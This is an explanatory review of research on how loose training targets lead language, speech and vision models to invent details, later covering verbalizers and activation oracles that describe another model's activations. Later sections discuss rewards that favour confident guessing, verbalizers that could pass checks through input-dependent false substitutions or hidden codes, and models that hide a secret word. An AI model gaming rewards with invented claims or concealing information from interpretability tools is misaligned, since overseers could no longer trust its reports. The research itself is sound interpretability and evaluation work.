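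A pretrained model may also have learned a famous person's birthplace in its earlier training, so it can produce the birthplace from the name alone. The biography would then contain a true statement that the table doesn't support. For obscure people, the same habit produces guesses. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that pretrained models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their data must get some arbitrary facts wrong, at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear only once in training. Having the information in the input isn't enough, however, if the model can't use it. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a person who is better at mental arithmetic than the model. A model that imitates this person will use a calculator too rarely, although both have seen the same numbers.

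How often the targets add a detail also matters. If a share *s* of the targets adds a detail with *n* equally likely values, a model that samples gets the detail wrong in *s*(1 − 1/*n*) of its outputs. A model that always takes the most likely next step gets it wrong in 1 − 1/*n* of them when *s* is above one half, and never mentions it when *s* is below. If 40% of the biographies gave birthplaces instead of 60%, the first model would get the birthplace wrong in 36% of its outputs and the second in none. But if writers add birthplaces mainly for politicians, the model can learn to invent them for politicians even when few biographies overall contain one.

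What a model learns also depends on whether its targets ever show what to do when information is missing. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which one door always earns 1 point but needs a code that the player has to work out by trial and error. The other doors open without a code, but only one of them earns 2 points and the rest lose 2. A demonstrator who knows the best door always opens it, so an imitator without that knowledge picks a door at random from those that need no code. With ten such doors, the imitator loses 1.6 points per game on average. It never learns to use the safe door, because the demonstrator never needs it.

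"Birthplace not stated" is one such safe alternative to inventing a birthplace. If writers used the phrase whenever the table lacked a birthplace, the model would learn to do so too. But 40% of the biographies leave out the birthplace for reasons unrelated to what the table contains, so a model trained on them learns how often to leave it out but not to base that choice on the table.

Finally, the outcome depends on whether anything penalizes unsupported content. Cross-entropy has no such penalty, and a later stage of training that rewards only correct answers can encourage more guessing. If a right city earns one point while a wrong city and "not stated" both earn none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 points, compared with zero for "not stated". Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the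 expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For the birthplaces, any deduction of more than one ninth of a point makes "not stated" the better choice. This scoring still rewards lucky guesses because it depends on whether an answer is true. Designers who want biographies to contain only what the table supports would have to penalize unsupported additions even when they are true.

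## What have summaries, table descriptions, translations and transcripts shown about loose targets?

If the biography example is a good guide, models that learn from loose targets will add unsupported details at least about as often as the writers did, and most of these details will be false. Researchers tested these predictions on real data mostly between 2019 and 2022, when models were far weaker. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what loose targets do than of how often current models invent details.

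### Summaries of news articles

XSum is a dataset of 226,711 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset separates from the rest of the text, and it often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat. For example, the text of one article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign for mayor of London doesn't include the year of the election, but the summary gives the year as 2016.

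Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators compare summaries with 500 of these articles. They counted a summary as unsupported only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. The table shows the results for the journalists' sentences and for four models trained on XSum.

| Author of the summary | Adds something not in the article | Misstates something in the article | Either |
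|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |

The models added unsupported content nearly as often as the journalists did. More than 90% of the models' additions were false. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions were true and didn't check them. One model wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, getting the first name, the party and the result wrong. The pretrained model's additions were true more often than the other models', presumably because it had learned some of the missing facts in its earlier training.

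Similar rates don't prove that the training summaries caused the additions, because Maynez and colleagues had no model trained on fully supported summaries for comparison. Imitating the training summaries also doesn't explain the misstatements well, because the models misstated the article's content more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' poor understanding of the articles.

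### Descriptions of tables

The 62% figure for WikiBio comes from *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019). Three workers judged whether each biography mentioned only what its table supported, but they often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer from a table.

Dhingra and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of biographies, counting additions against a text even if they were true and considering how natural and informative it was. On the resulting scale, the original biographies scored 0.20 and a fill-in-the-blanks template scored −0.19. A network that could copy words directly from the table scored 0.40, although it had trained on the same kind of loose biographies. A model can therefore produce better texts than its targets, but the score doesn't measure how often the network invented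 something.

Loose targets also distort the automatic scores that developers use to compare models. One WikiBio table describes the drummer Michael Dahlquist without naming his band, while the biography places him in the Seattle band Silkworm. Dhingra and colleagues wrote several alternative descriptions and scored them with BLEU, which measures phrase overlap with the reference text. A description that put Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead scored 0.79, and one that only called him a drummer scored 0.71. The false description scored higher because it had the same form as the reference.

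This can lead developers to choose the wrong model. Across 13 settings of the copying network, those with higher scores on ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, tended to get worse human judgments (a correlation of −0.59). As with the online workers' labels on tweets, a model scored higher on the test for sharing the flaws of its training data.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, provide more direct evidence by correcting the training data. They used a dataset in which online workers described restaurants from lists of attributes such as price and location. The workers sometimes omitted, added or changed an attribute. For example, one worker wrote that a riverside coffee shop was in the city center. The researchers wrote a script that corrected the lists to match the descriptions and left the descriptions unchanged.

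They then trained the same kind of network on the original data, on fully corrected data, and on versions with only the omissions or only the additions corrected. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of all attributes in the original test set.

| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| Only additions corrected | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 |
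| Only omissions corrected | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| Fully corrected | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Fully correcting the training data removed 94% of the errors. With an extra component that chose the most accurate of several candidate texts, the error rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, a 97% reduction. But almost all of these errors were omissions. The network rarely added anything even when it trained on the original data, so the experiment shows that loose targets teach a model to leave things out but provides little evidence about whether they teach it to invent things.

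This may be partly because the network searched for likely complete texts, a method that can drop supported details. The correction also increased the number of distinct attribute lists in the training data from 4,862 to 8,362, and this greater variety may account for some of the improvement. Another type of network that Dušek and colleagues tried, which performed poorly on the dataset in general, improved only from 31.5% to 29.4%.

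### Conversations based on a passage

Conversational models may add unsupported content more often than the people they learned from. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) studied three datasets in which people had a text, such as a short Wikipedia passage, in front of them as they chatted. Two linguists judged samples of about 200 replies from people and from models trained on each dataset. The table gives the share of replies at least partly unsupported by the text.

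| Dataset | People | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

DoHA has a separate mechanism for processing the passage. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 that is given markers for objective, well-supported replies. The markers brought its rate on Wizard of Wikipedia well below the human rate, but 42% of its replies there stuck to the passage and did not respond to the conversation, often copying large parts of the text.

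More than half of the unsupported replies that people wrote shared opinions, feelings or experiences. These are errors only if the designers want every reply to come from the passage. But a model has no experiences, so it has to make something up when it imitates a person who mentions a favorite film or a childhood pet.

We would expect the increase from people to models if models favor their most likely words. Dziri and colleagues had the models pick each word at random from the smallest set of likely words with a combined probability of at least 60%. Under this rule, the biography model would always go on to name a birthplace, because that option alone reaches 60% and the rule drops the option of stopping. Dziri and colleagues suspect instead that the most likely reply is usually well supported and that random choice leads the models away from it. They didn't test this, but comparing different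 ways of picking words from the same model would help decide between the two explanations.

### Four kinds of mismatched translation

The experiments so far used whatever mismatches the writers had produced. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, instead created mismatches with different patterns. They started with about 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences from translated talks and added 21,000 pairs in which the target was unrelated to the source, about 12% of the resulting training data.

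The four versions of this data differed in which side of the added pairs repeated. Raunak and colleagues trained a small translation model on each version and tested every model on the same 21 sentences. These sentences were also the repeated sources, so only the models trained on repeated sources had seen them before. The table shows how many of the test sentences each model translated into unrelated text.

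| Sources in the added pairs | Targets in the added pairs | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 different sentences | 21,000 different sentences | 7 | 3 |
| 21,000 different sentences | 21 sentences, each used 1,000 times | 9, of which 8 copied a training target | 2, both copies of a training target |
| 21 sentences, each used 1,000 times | 21,000 different sentences | 16 with looping phrases | 10 with looping phrases |
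| 21 sentences, each used 1,000 times | One fixed wrong sentence per source | All 21, with the fixed wrong sentence | All 21, with the fixed wrong sentence |
| No added pairs | No added pairs | 0 | 0 |

When each source always came with the same wrong target, the error was completely predictable and the models learned it perfectly. The error did not spread to ordinary test sentences, on which the German-to-English model had a BLEU score of 33.9, compared with 33.7 for the model trained without the added pairs.

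When each source came with a thousand unrelated targets, the model could learn that the target would be unrelated, but it couldn't predict what the target would say. This is an extreme version of the missing birthplace. The best the model could do was learn what English sentences look like in general, and it tended to string together common phrases and repeat them. One output began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeated itself.

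Repeated targets had a different effect. A model was trained on each of the 21 targets a thousand times with different sources, so it memorized these sentences and sometimes produced them for sources that were not in its training data. For example, it translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a report of a football player's delight at a victory.

The errors may have been systematic even in the version in which nothing repeated, though they look like random errors that one might expect a model to ignore. The mismatched sentences came from a different collection, called WMT, as did the 21 test sentences. Every WMT sentence in the training data had an unrelated target, and a model may have been able to tell the two collections apart by their style.

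Another result from Raunak and colleagues supports this reading. They had the models translate many sentences and used a program to estimate how many translations were inventions. On the German sentences from the original talks, the program flagged 119 translations by the model whose added pairs never repeated and 120 by the model with no added pairs. On a million English sentences from WMT, it flagged 5,009 translations by the corresponding English-to-German model, but there is no WMT figure for a model without added pairs to compare this with.

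With only 21 test sentences, the difference between seven and nine inventions could easily be chance, but the difference between zero and sixteen could not. The ordinary test scores barely reflected these inventions. From German to English, the models with added pairs all scored between 33.3 and 34.0.

Developers often train new models on the output of old ones, which can spread the problem. When Raunak and colleagues translated the original German sentences to make such training data, the program flagged 41 human translations, 120 translations from the model with no added pairs, and 688 from the model that had learned repeated targets. They didn't train new models on these translations.

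### Subtitles and silent recordings

The clearest evidence from speech comes from Whisper, a widely used transcription model that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that early versions often guessed who was speaking and almost always got the name wrong. Many of the training transcripts named the speaker, but Whisper processes only 30 seconds of audio at a time, which rarely reveals the name. The researchers stopped the guessing by briefly training Whisper further on transcripts without speakers' names.

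This is the same problem as in the biography example, with a name instead of a birthplace. Changing the targets removed the behavior, but Radford and colleagues give no figures and don't describe a comparison in which Whisper got the same amount of extra training on transcripts that did contain names.

Whisper is better known for writing text when nobody is speaking. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) played it 301,317 recordings without speech, such as animal noises, machine sounds and silence. It wrote words for 40.3% of them. About 35% of these outputs were "thank you" or "thanks for watching", and some credited the subtitles to an online community of volunteers.

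The wording almost certainly comes from video subtitles, as Barański and colleagues point out, but that doesn't explain why it appears when there is no speech. The missing-information account doesn't directly apply, because a silent recording, unlike a recording of an unknown speaker, is enough to determine the right output, which is no text.

Whisper may have learned such phrases as the right answer because subtitles really did contain them over closing music or silence. Or it may have seen too few silent recordings with empty transcripts. *Swedish Whispers* (2025) gives this second hypothesis as its reason for including 100 hours of audio without speech when training a Swedish version. Radford and colleagues did train the original Whisper on segments without speech, but used only a sample of them. A direct test would compare two models trained from scratch, one with the stray subtitles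 and one without, but Barański and colleagues didn't run one.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) provides indirect evidence from 33 pairs of short training runs on Whisper large-v3, with identical settings within each pair. In one run of each pair, 77% of the training clips had no speech and an empty transcript. The other run's training data also included 22,845 synthetic clips in which a voice spoke one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent.

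Before this training, Whisper wrote words for 99.9% of 4,421 real recordings without a voice. The figure stayed above 90% in many of the runs without the spoken phrases. Two of those runs lowered it to 15% and 7%, but these versions also missed many phrases that people had spoken. Adding the spoken phrases made the model invent words less often in 31 of the 33 pairs and recognize spoken phrases better in 32. The version that Zolkepli considers best wrote words for 47.8% of the voiceless recordings. On a separate set of 42 clips of silence or background noise, it did so for 2.4%, compared with 61.9% before training.

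These results are some evidence against the idea that the habit comes simply from a shortage of silent examples, since adding thousands of them often changed little. But each run covered only 16,000 clips, which is tiny compared with Whisper's original training. We also can't infer the cause from a successful repair, because correct targets could suppress the habit whatever caused it.

In a 2024 study of people with aphasia, a language disorder, Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, according to Zolkepli's summary. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who paused longer.

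Newer speech models still produce text when there is no speech to transcribe. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR did so for 25.2% of noise-only recordings, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. The rate depends heavily on the recordings, so these figures don't show that the newer models are better than Whisper. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% for Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech, more than twice what Barański and colleagues found for the same model.

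Researchers disagree about whether models trained on Whisper's transcripts inherit its tendency to invent text. Developers usually filter out transcripts that look invented before training. Zolkepli argues that this also removes nearly every silent recording, so the new model never learns to leave a transcript blank. But *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, which was trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

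Subtitles also reword what was said. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) notes that professional subtitlers shorten sentences and change tenses. A model trained on their subtitles will do the same, which is useful for making subtitles but not for a word-for-word record. In *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling* (2025), removing the subtitles that differed most from the speech improved a model that treated all subtitles as exact transcripts. The study measured the share of wrong words, which doesn't separate invented words from reworded ones.

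### Captions that mention more than a model can see

LLaVA-Instruct, a popular training set from 2023, contains 158,000 examples about images that GPT-4 wrote without seeing them. It worked from short captions and a list of objects with their positions, and filled in the rest. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated in *HalluciDoctor* that 28.1% of the sentences named an object that wasn't in the picture. They had several vision models answer questions about each detail and removed the details that didn't match the answers. This reduced the figure to 8.3%.

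Training the model MiniGPT-4 on the original descriptions increased the invented content in its output, and the increase was smaller with the cleaned descriptions. The full method reduced invented content by 44.6%, but it also added new examples that placed objects in unusual scenes, so cleaning accounts for only part of that reduction.

Many of GPT-4's details were false. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) tested whether even true captions can teach a model to invent details when the model can't make out what they describe. It used long, detailed captions written by people. One describes three limousines under a monorail track and names a hotel in the background, details that a small model may be unable to see.

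Before training each model, Yanuka and colleagues had it answer each of a set of questions about the pictures several times. If it got more than 20% of the answers to a question wrong, they removed the corresponding detail from the caption or made it vaguer, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". They then trained one copy of the model on the original captions and another on the adapted ones. Human judges checked the models' statements against the pictures.

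| Model | Contradicted by the picture, original captions | Contradicted by the picture, adapted captions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 33.4% | 17.1% |
| TinyLLaVA | 51.8% | 34.5% |
| PaliGemma | 20.4% | 18.3% |

This is strong evidence that loose targets can cause invention, because the pictures were the same and the original captions were accurate. Whether a caption was loose depended on how much the model could make out in the picture, so the same caption could be a good target for one model and a bad one for another. However, the judges saw only 20 pictures per model, and PaliGemma's small improvement could be chance.

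The adapted captions also made the models' descriptions shorter and less complete. LLaVA-7B's average description shrank from 109 words to 55, and the share of the reference details it covered fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. Yanuka and colleagues also tried cutting whole sentences from the captions and having another model simplify them, but both methods gave a worse balance between detail and accuracy, so shorter descriptions alone don't explain the improvement.

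Other evidence on images is only correlational. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) finds that models tend to invent objects that are common in their training data or that often appear alongside objects in the picture. For example, a model describing a picture of a laptop may add a mouse and keyboard. This fits the idea that models rely on frequencies in their training data when they can't make out what is in an image, but it doesn't show that loose captions cause the errors, since accurate captions would teach a model the same associations.

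*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) finds that vision-language models still mention objects that aren't in the image in short captions, and do so more often in long ones. The study doesn't trace these errors to the models' training captions.

### How much loose targets can explain

Models also invent facts when researchers try to make the targets match the inputs. For *ToTTo* (2020), a collection of Wikipedia tables, annotators marked the cells that supported a sentence, then edited the sentence until it contained nothing else. The best models of the time still struggled to stay faithful to the tables. However, *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the annotators didn't always mark the cells a sentence needed, so a model that is given only the marked cells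 still trains on some loose targets.

Even so, loose targets can't be the only cause of these errors, because LLaVA-7B still contradicted the picture in 17.1% of its statements after Yanuka and colleagues removed the details it couldn't see. Some of the remaining errors may come from its earlier training, and others from failures to recognize what was in the picture.

The share of errors that loose targets explain depends on the task and the type of error. Correcting the training data removed at least 94% of the errors in one network's restaurant descriptions, nearly all of which were omissions. Adapting the captions removed 49% of LLaVA-7B's contradictions, 33% of TinyLLaVA's and 10% of PaliGemma's. For XSum, the estimate is only indirect. The journalists added information often enough to account for all of the models' additions, but they misstated articles only about 40% as often as the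 models did. The experiments don't support any estimate for the text Whisper invents during silence.

These percentages don't cleanly separate errors caused by the targets from errors caused by the model, because the causes can depend on each other. Suppose GPT-2 adds unsupported content to 81% of its replies both because 62% of people's replies contain some and because the way it picks words favors the most likely ones. Then better data and a different way of picking words could each remove some of the same errors.

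## What happens when models are trained to describe another model's internal state?

Verbalizers are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. Researchers train them because a model's internal state may contain information that doesn't appear in its output, such as a representation that it is probably being tested. People can't check these descriptions the way they can check a caption against its picture, because nobody knows how to read most of what an activation's numbers encode.

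A verbalizer needs training targets, but nobody can write true descriptions of another model's activations. Researchers instead rely on the text that the subject model (the model under study) was reading. The target may be a summary of that text, an answer to a question about it, or the text itself. But an activation comes from one layer of the network at one point in the text, so it may hold only part of what the text says, and a target that is accurate about the text may include information the activation doesn't contain.

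Conversely, if the subject model represents the text incorrectly, a correct description of its activation would be false as a description of the text. Researchers usually can't detect such cases, so they measure invention by comparing a verbalizer's claims with the text. These figures are only indirect evidence of how well a verbalizer does its job, which is to describe the subject model's internal state.

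### Summaries first, then reconstruction

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to get around the lack of true targets by pairing the verbalizer with a reconstructor, a second model that turns a description back into an activation. If the result is close to the original activation, the description must contain information about that activation. The researchers work mostly at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

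The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model. A copy that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tune both on summaries. They cut off snippets of text at random points and record the subject model's activation at the last token (a word or part of a word). Claude Opus 4.5 reads each snippet and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The researchers fine-tune the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. They acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking Claude to imagine what another model is thinking, and that this introduces unknown biases.

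The second stage doesn't use the summaries. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, the reconstructor turns it into an estimate ĥ(*z*), and the verbalizer's reward is

−‖*h* − ĥ(*z*)‖²,

the negative squared distance between the two. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely, while a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from where it started. The reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions. The researchers track progress by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

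The first stage can teach the verbalizer to invent details, because Claude writes the target summaries from the whole snippet but the verbalizer gets only one activation. For example, one snippet described a political purge in Korea and broke off partway through the word "Joseon", the name of the ruling dynasty. Claude's summary gave the exact date of the arrests. If the activation at "Jos" doesn't contain that date, the verbalizer can learn only that summaries of such texts tend to include dates.

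Trained verbalizers make the errors one would expect from this. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text never mentions. According to Zhang and Turner's reading of Anthropic's results, the verbalizer's claims were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about other details. This pattern fits the idea that the activation holds the topic but not the names. It would also fit a verbalizer that was trained on perfect targets but was worse at reading details than themes.

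The descriptions contain information about the activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, its verbalizer mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description (and made matching edits to other words), turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, although the edit succeeded only about half the time. In an audit, descriptions also helped the researchers find faulty training data behind unexpected replies in Russian. It is hard to tell which claims in a description to believe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting recurring themes over individual details.

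### Which errors survive reconstruction

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much the starting summaries matter by corrupting them. They used Anthropic's published code to train verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used.

In the simplest experiment, the same sentence was added to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After fine-tuning, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with that sentence. The second stage of training removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12% of the way through.

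They next had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries, for example by comparing the structure of a list to Carthaginian merchant networks. This was harder to separate from the useful content, but the share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. By the end, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed any affection for it.

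In the last experiment, Claude was told to make every statement false. It summarized an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art by claiming that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude didn't follow the instruction perfectly, because it almost always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, including "wheat" in this case.

Zhang and Turner then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the verbalizers' claims about 1,000 new texts. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows whether it is also true of the activation.

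| Starting summaries | Reconstruction after fine-tuning | Reconstruction at the end | Plausible claims after fine-tuning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false start barely reduced reconstruction quality, yet more than 99% of the resulting claims were implausible. The second stage made the descriptions less accurate even after an ordinary start.

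The difference between the slogan and the false summaries comes from what the reward measures. A description earns a high reward if it helps the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. The slogan was the same for every activation, so it gave no information about any of them and used up part of the 150-token limit. Replacing it with almost anything that varied with the activation would raise the reward.

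A verbalizer's false statements can vary with the activation in a regular way. Suppose it writes "Lisbon" whenever the activation represents Porto and "Madrid" whenever it represents Seville. The reconstructor can learn these substitutions and rebuild the activations as well as it could from the right names. Reconstruction therefore removes errors that are the same for every input, but not errors that depend on the input. Fine-tuning would teach both kinds, because both are predictable.

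Zhang and Turner offer two explanations, which may both be true, for how nearly all-false descriptions can support such good reconstruction. First, the few true parts may provide most of the useful information, especially the correct quotation of the last words. In a side experiment, they kept only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, and still reached a reconstruction score of 0.67. Second, the false claims may be related to the text in ways the reconstructor can learn, as in the example with the cities.

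Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their verbalizers used a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps details such as "Lisbon", so the test can't detect false details that work as substitutes for true ones.

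The run with false summaries is direct evidence that the content of the targets affects how much a verbalizer invents, because it otherwise used the same method as the run with ordinary summaries. At the end, the verbalizer with ordinary summaries still made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the one with false summaries. However, the false summaries were wrong rather than loose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loose targets.

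The ordinary run is more relevant to that question. Claude could see the text when it wrote those summaries and wasn't told to lie, yet 79% of the claims made by the verbalizer trained on them were implausible. This could be because the summaries, though accurate, contained more information than the activations did, or because the verbalizer was a small model that had trained too briefly to read activations well. Removing details that a verbalizer can't recover from the summaries, as Yanuka and colleagues did with captions, would help separate the two explanations.

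### Does invention grow as reconstruction improves?

Researchers disagree about how the second stage affects the invention of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which they take as a sign that the reward probably doesn't encourage invention directly. They had some reason to expect a decline, because deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this pattern was noisy.

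In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran Anthropic's recipe on three open models and found that the models invented more as reconstruction improved. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects into one index, which had correlations with reconstruction of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because writing defects make up half of the index and any two quantities that rise during the same training run will correlate. But the share of unsupported claims also rose when measured separately, which is consistent with Zhang and Turner's finding that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

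The two groups may both be right about their own models. Anthropic studied much larger models, used longer descriptions, and had a different model as judge. Lek and colleagues count claims that the text doesn't support, while Anthropic's researchers count only those that are verifiably false. Lek and colleagues also scored the verbalizers Anthropic released for open models, but only the finished versions, so they couldn't tell whether invention had grown during training.

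Anthropic also found that deleting a false claim hurt reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. This suggests how the reward could encourage made-up claims even though true claims help more. If a description names the wrong king of the right dynasty, it still gives the reconstructor information about the dynasty. A verbalizer that can't identify the king may therefore get a higher reward by naming one than by leaving the name out.

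Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness in the reward. For activations of length 1, the lowest average squared error that a reconstructor can achieve from a description *z* is

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖,

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all activations that *z* could describe. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description that narrows it down to east or west is true and informative, but the two directions average to zero, just as all four do. The error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for this information.

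An alternative method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between north and east, a description that narrows the answer to east or west helps it choose east. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

| Subject model | Anthropic's released verbalizer | Rerun of Anthropic's recipe | Flow-NLA |
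|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about equally useful under both rewards. A judge who saw only the description correctly answered between 78% and 84% of questions about the text's topic, grammar and similar properties.

Under Anthropic's recipe, unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points during the second stage, so most were already present after training on the summaries. Under Flow-NLA, the rate stayed near or below its starting level. The simplest interpretation is that the first stage produces most of the unsupported claims and the original reward adds more. The loose summaries are a likely cause of the first-stage claims, but Lek and colleagues didn't vary them. They also warn that differences in how they ran the models make it hard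 to attribute the improvement to the change of reward alone.

### Rewarding claims that a judge can check

A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained three verbalizers for 50 steps beyond their initial 500, with an additional reward. A language model compared each description with the text, rewarding verifiably true claims and penalizing verifiably false ones. Accuracy improved substantially. Editing the descriptions then had less influence on the subject model's behavior, but the researchers saw no other meaningful loss.

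With the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A penalty for false claims makes it safer to write "a historical text" than to name a dynasty. The adapted captions were also less complete.

The judge can check only claims about the text, so this reward doesn't directly improve claims about the subject model's internal state and could make them worse. For example, if the subject model wrongly represents a user as Russian, a verbalizer that reports this faithfully might be penalized for a false claim about the user. Lek and colleagues raise a related concern that supervision from the source text would favor what is in the text over what a reader can extract from the activation.

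### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers specific questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples of three types. In the first, the subject model was given instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about them. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the tokens whose activations it received.

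An activation *v* enters the oracle at a placeholder in its prompt. There, the oracle's own activation *h* becomes

*h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖,

so the oracle receives the direction of *v*, rescaled to match the size of its own activations.

Oracles can find information that no text contains. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The oracle had never trained on activations from models with secrets.

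Models trained to describe another model's internal state give unreliable answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspect that the training targets are part of the reason. They argue that the target answers in LatentQA, a dataset of questions about instructions, often can't be read easily from the activations, so an oracle trained to produce them learns to guess.

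The replacement for LatentQA uses texts in which the subject model reasons through a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 divided each text in two and wrote a question about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. Replacing LatentQA with these questions, and changing nothing else, raised the average score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. This was the largest gain from any single change.

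This only weakly supports the loose-target explanation. The new data also came from a newer model and concerned the subject model's own reasoning, so several things changed at once. Nobody checked that the activations contained the answers. The tests also measure much more than whether the oracle makes things up, and Bauer and colleagues report that measured hallucination went up at first. They attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims, which are easier to recognize as false.

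They also found that oracles invented less when they received activations from more points in the text, and the decrease was roughly linear. This would be expected if oracles guess when the activations don't contain the answer, but it doesn't show that they learned to guess from LatentQA.

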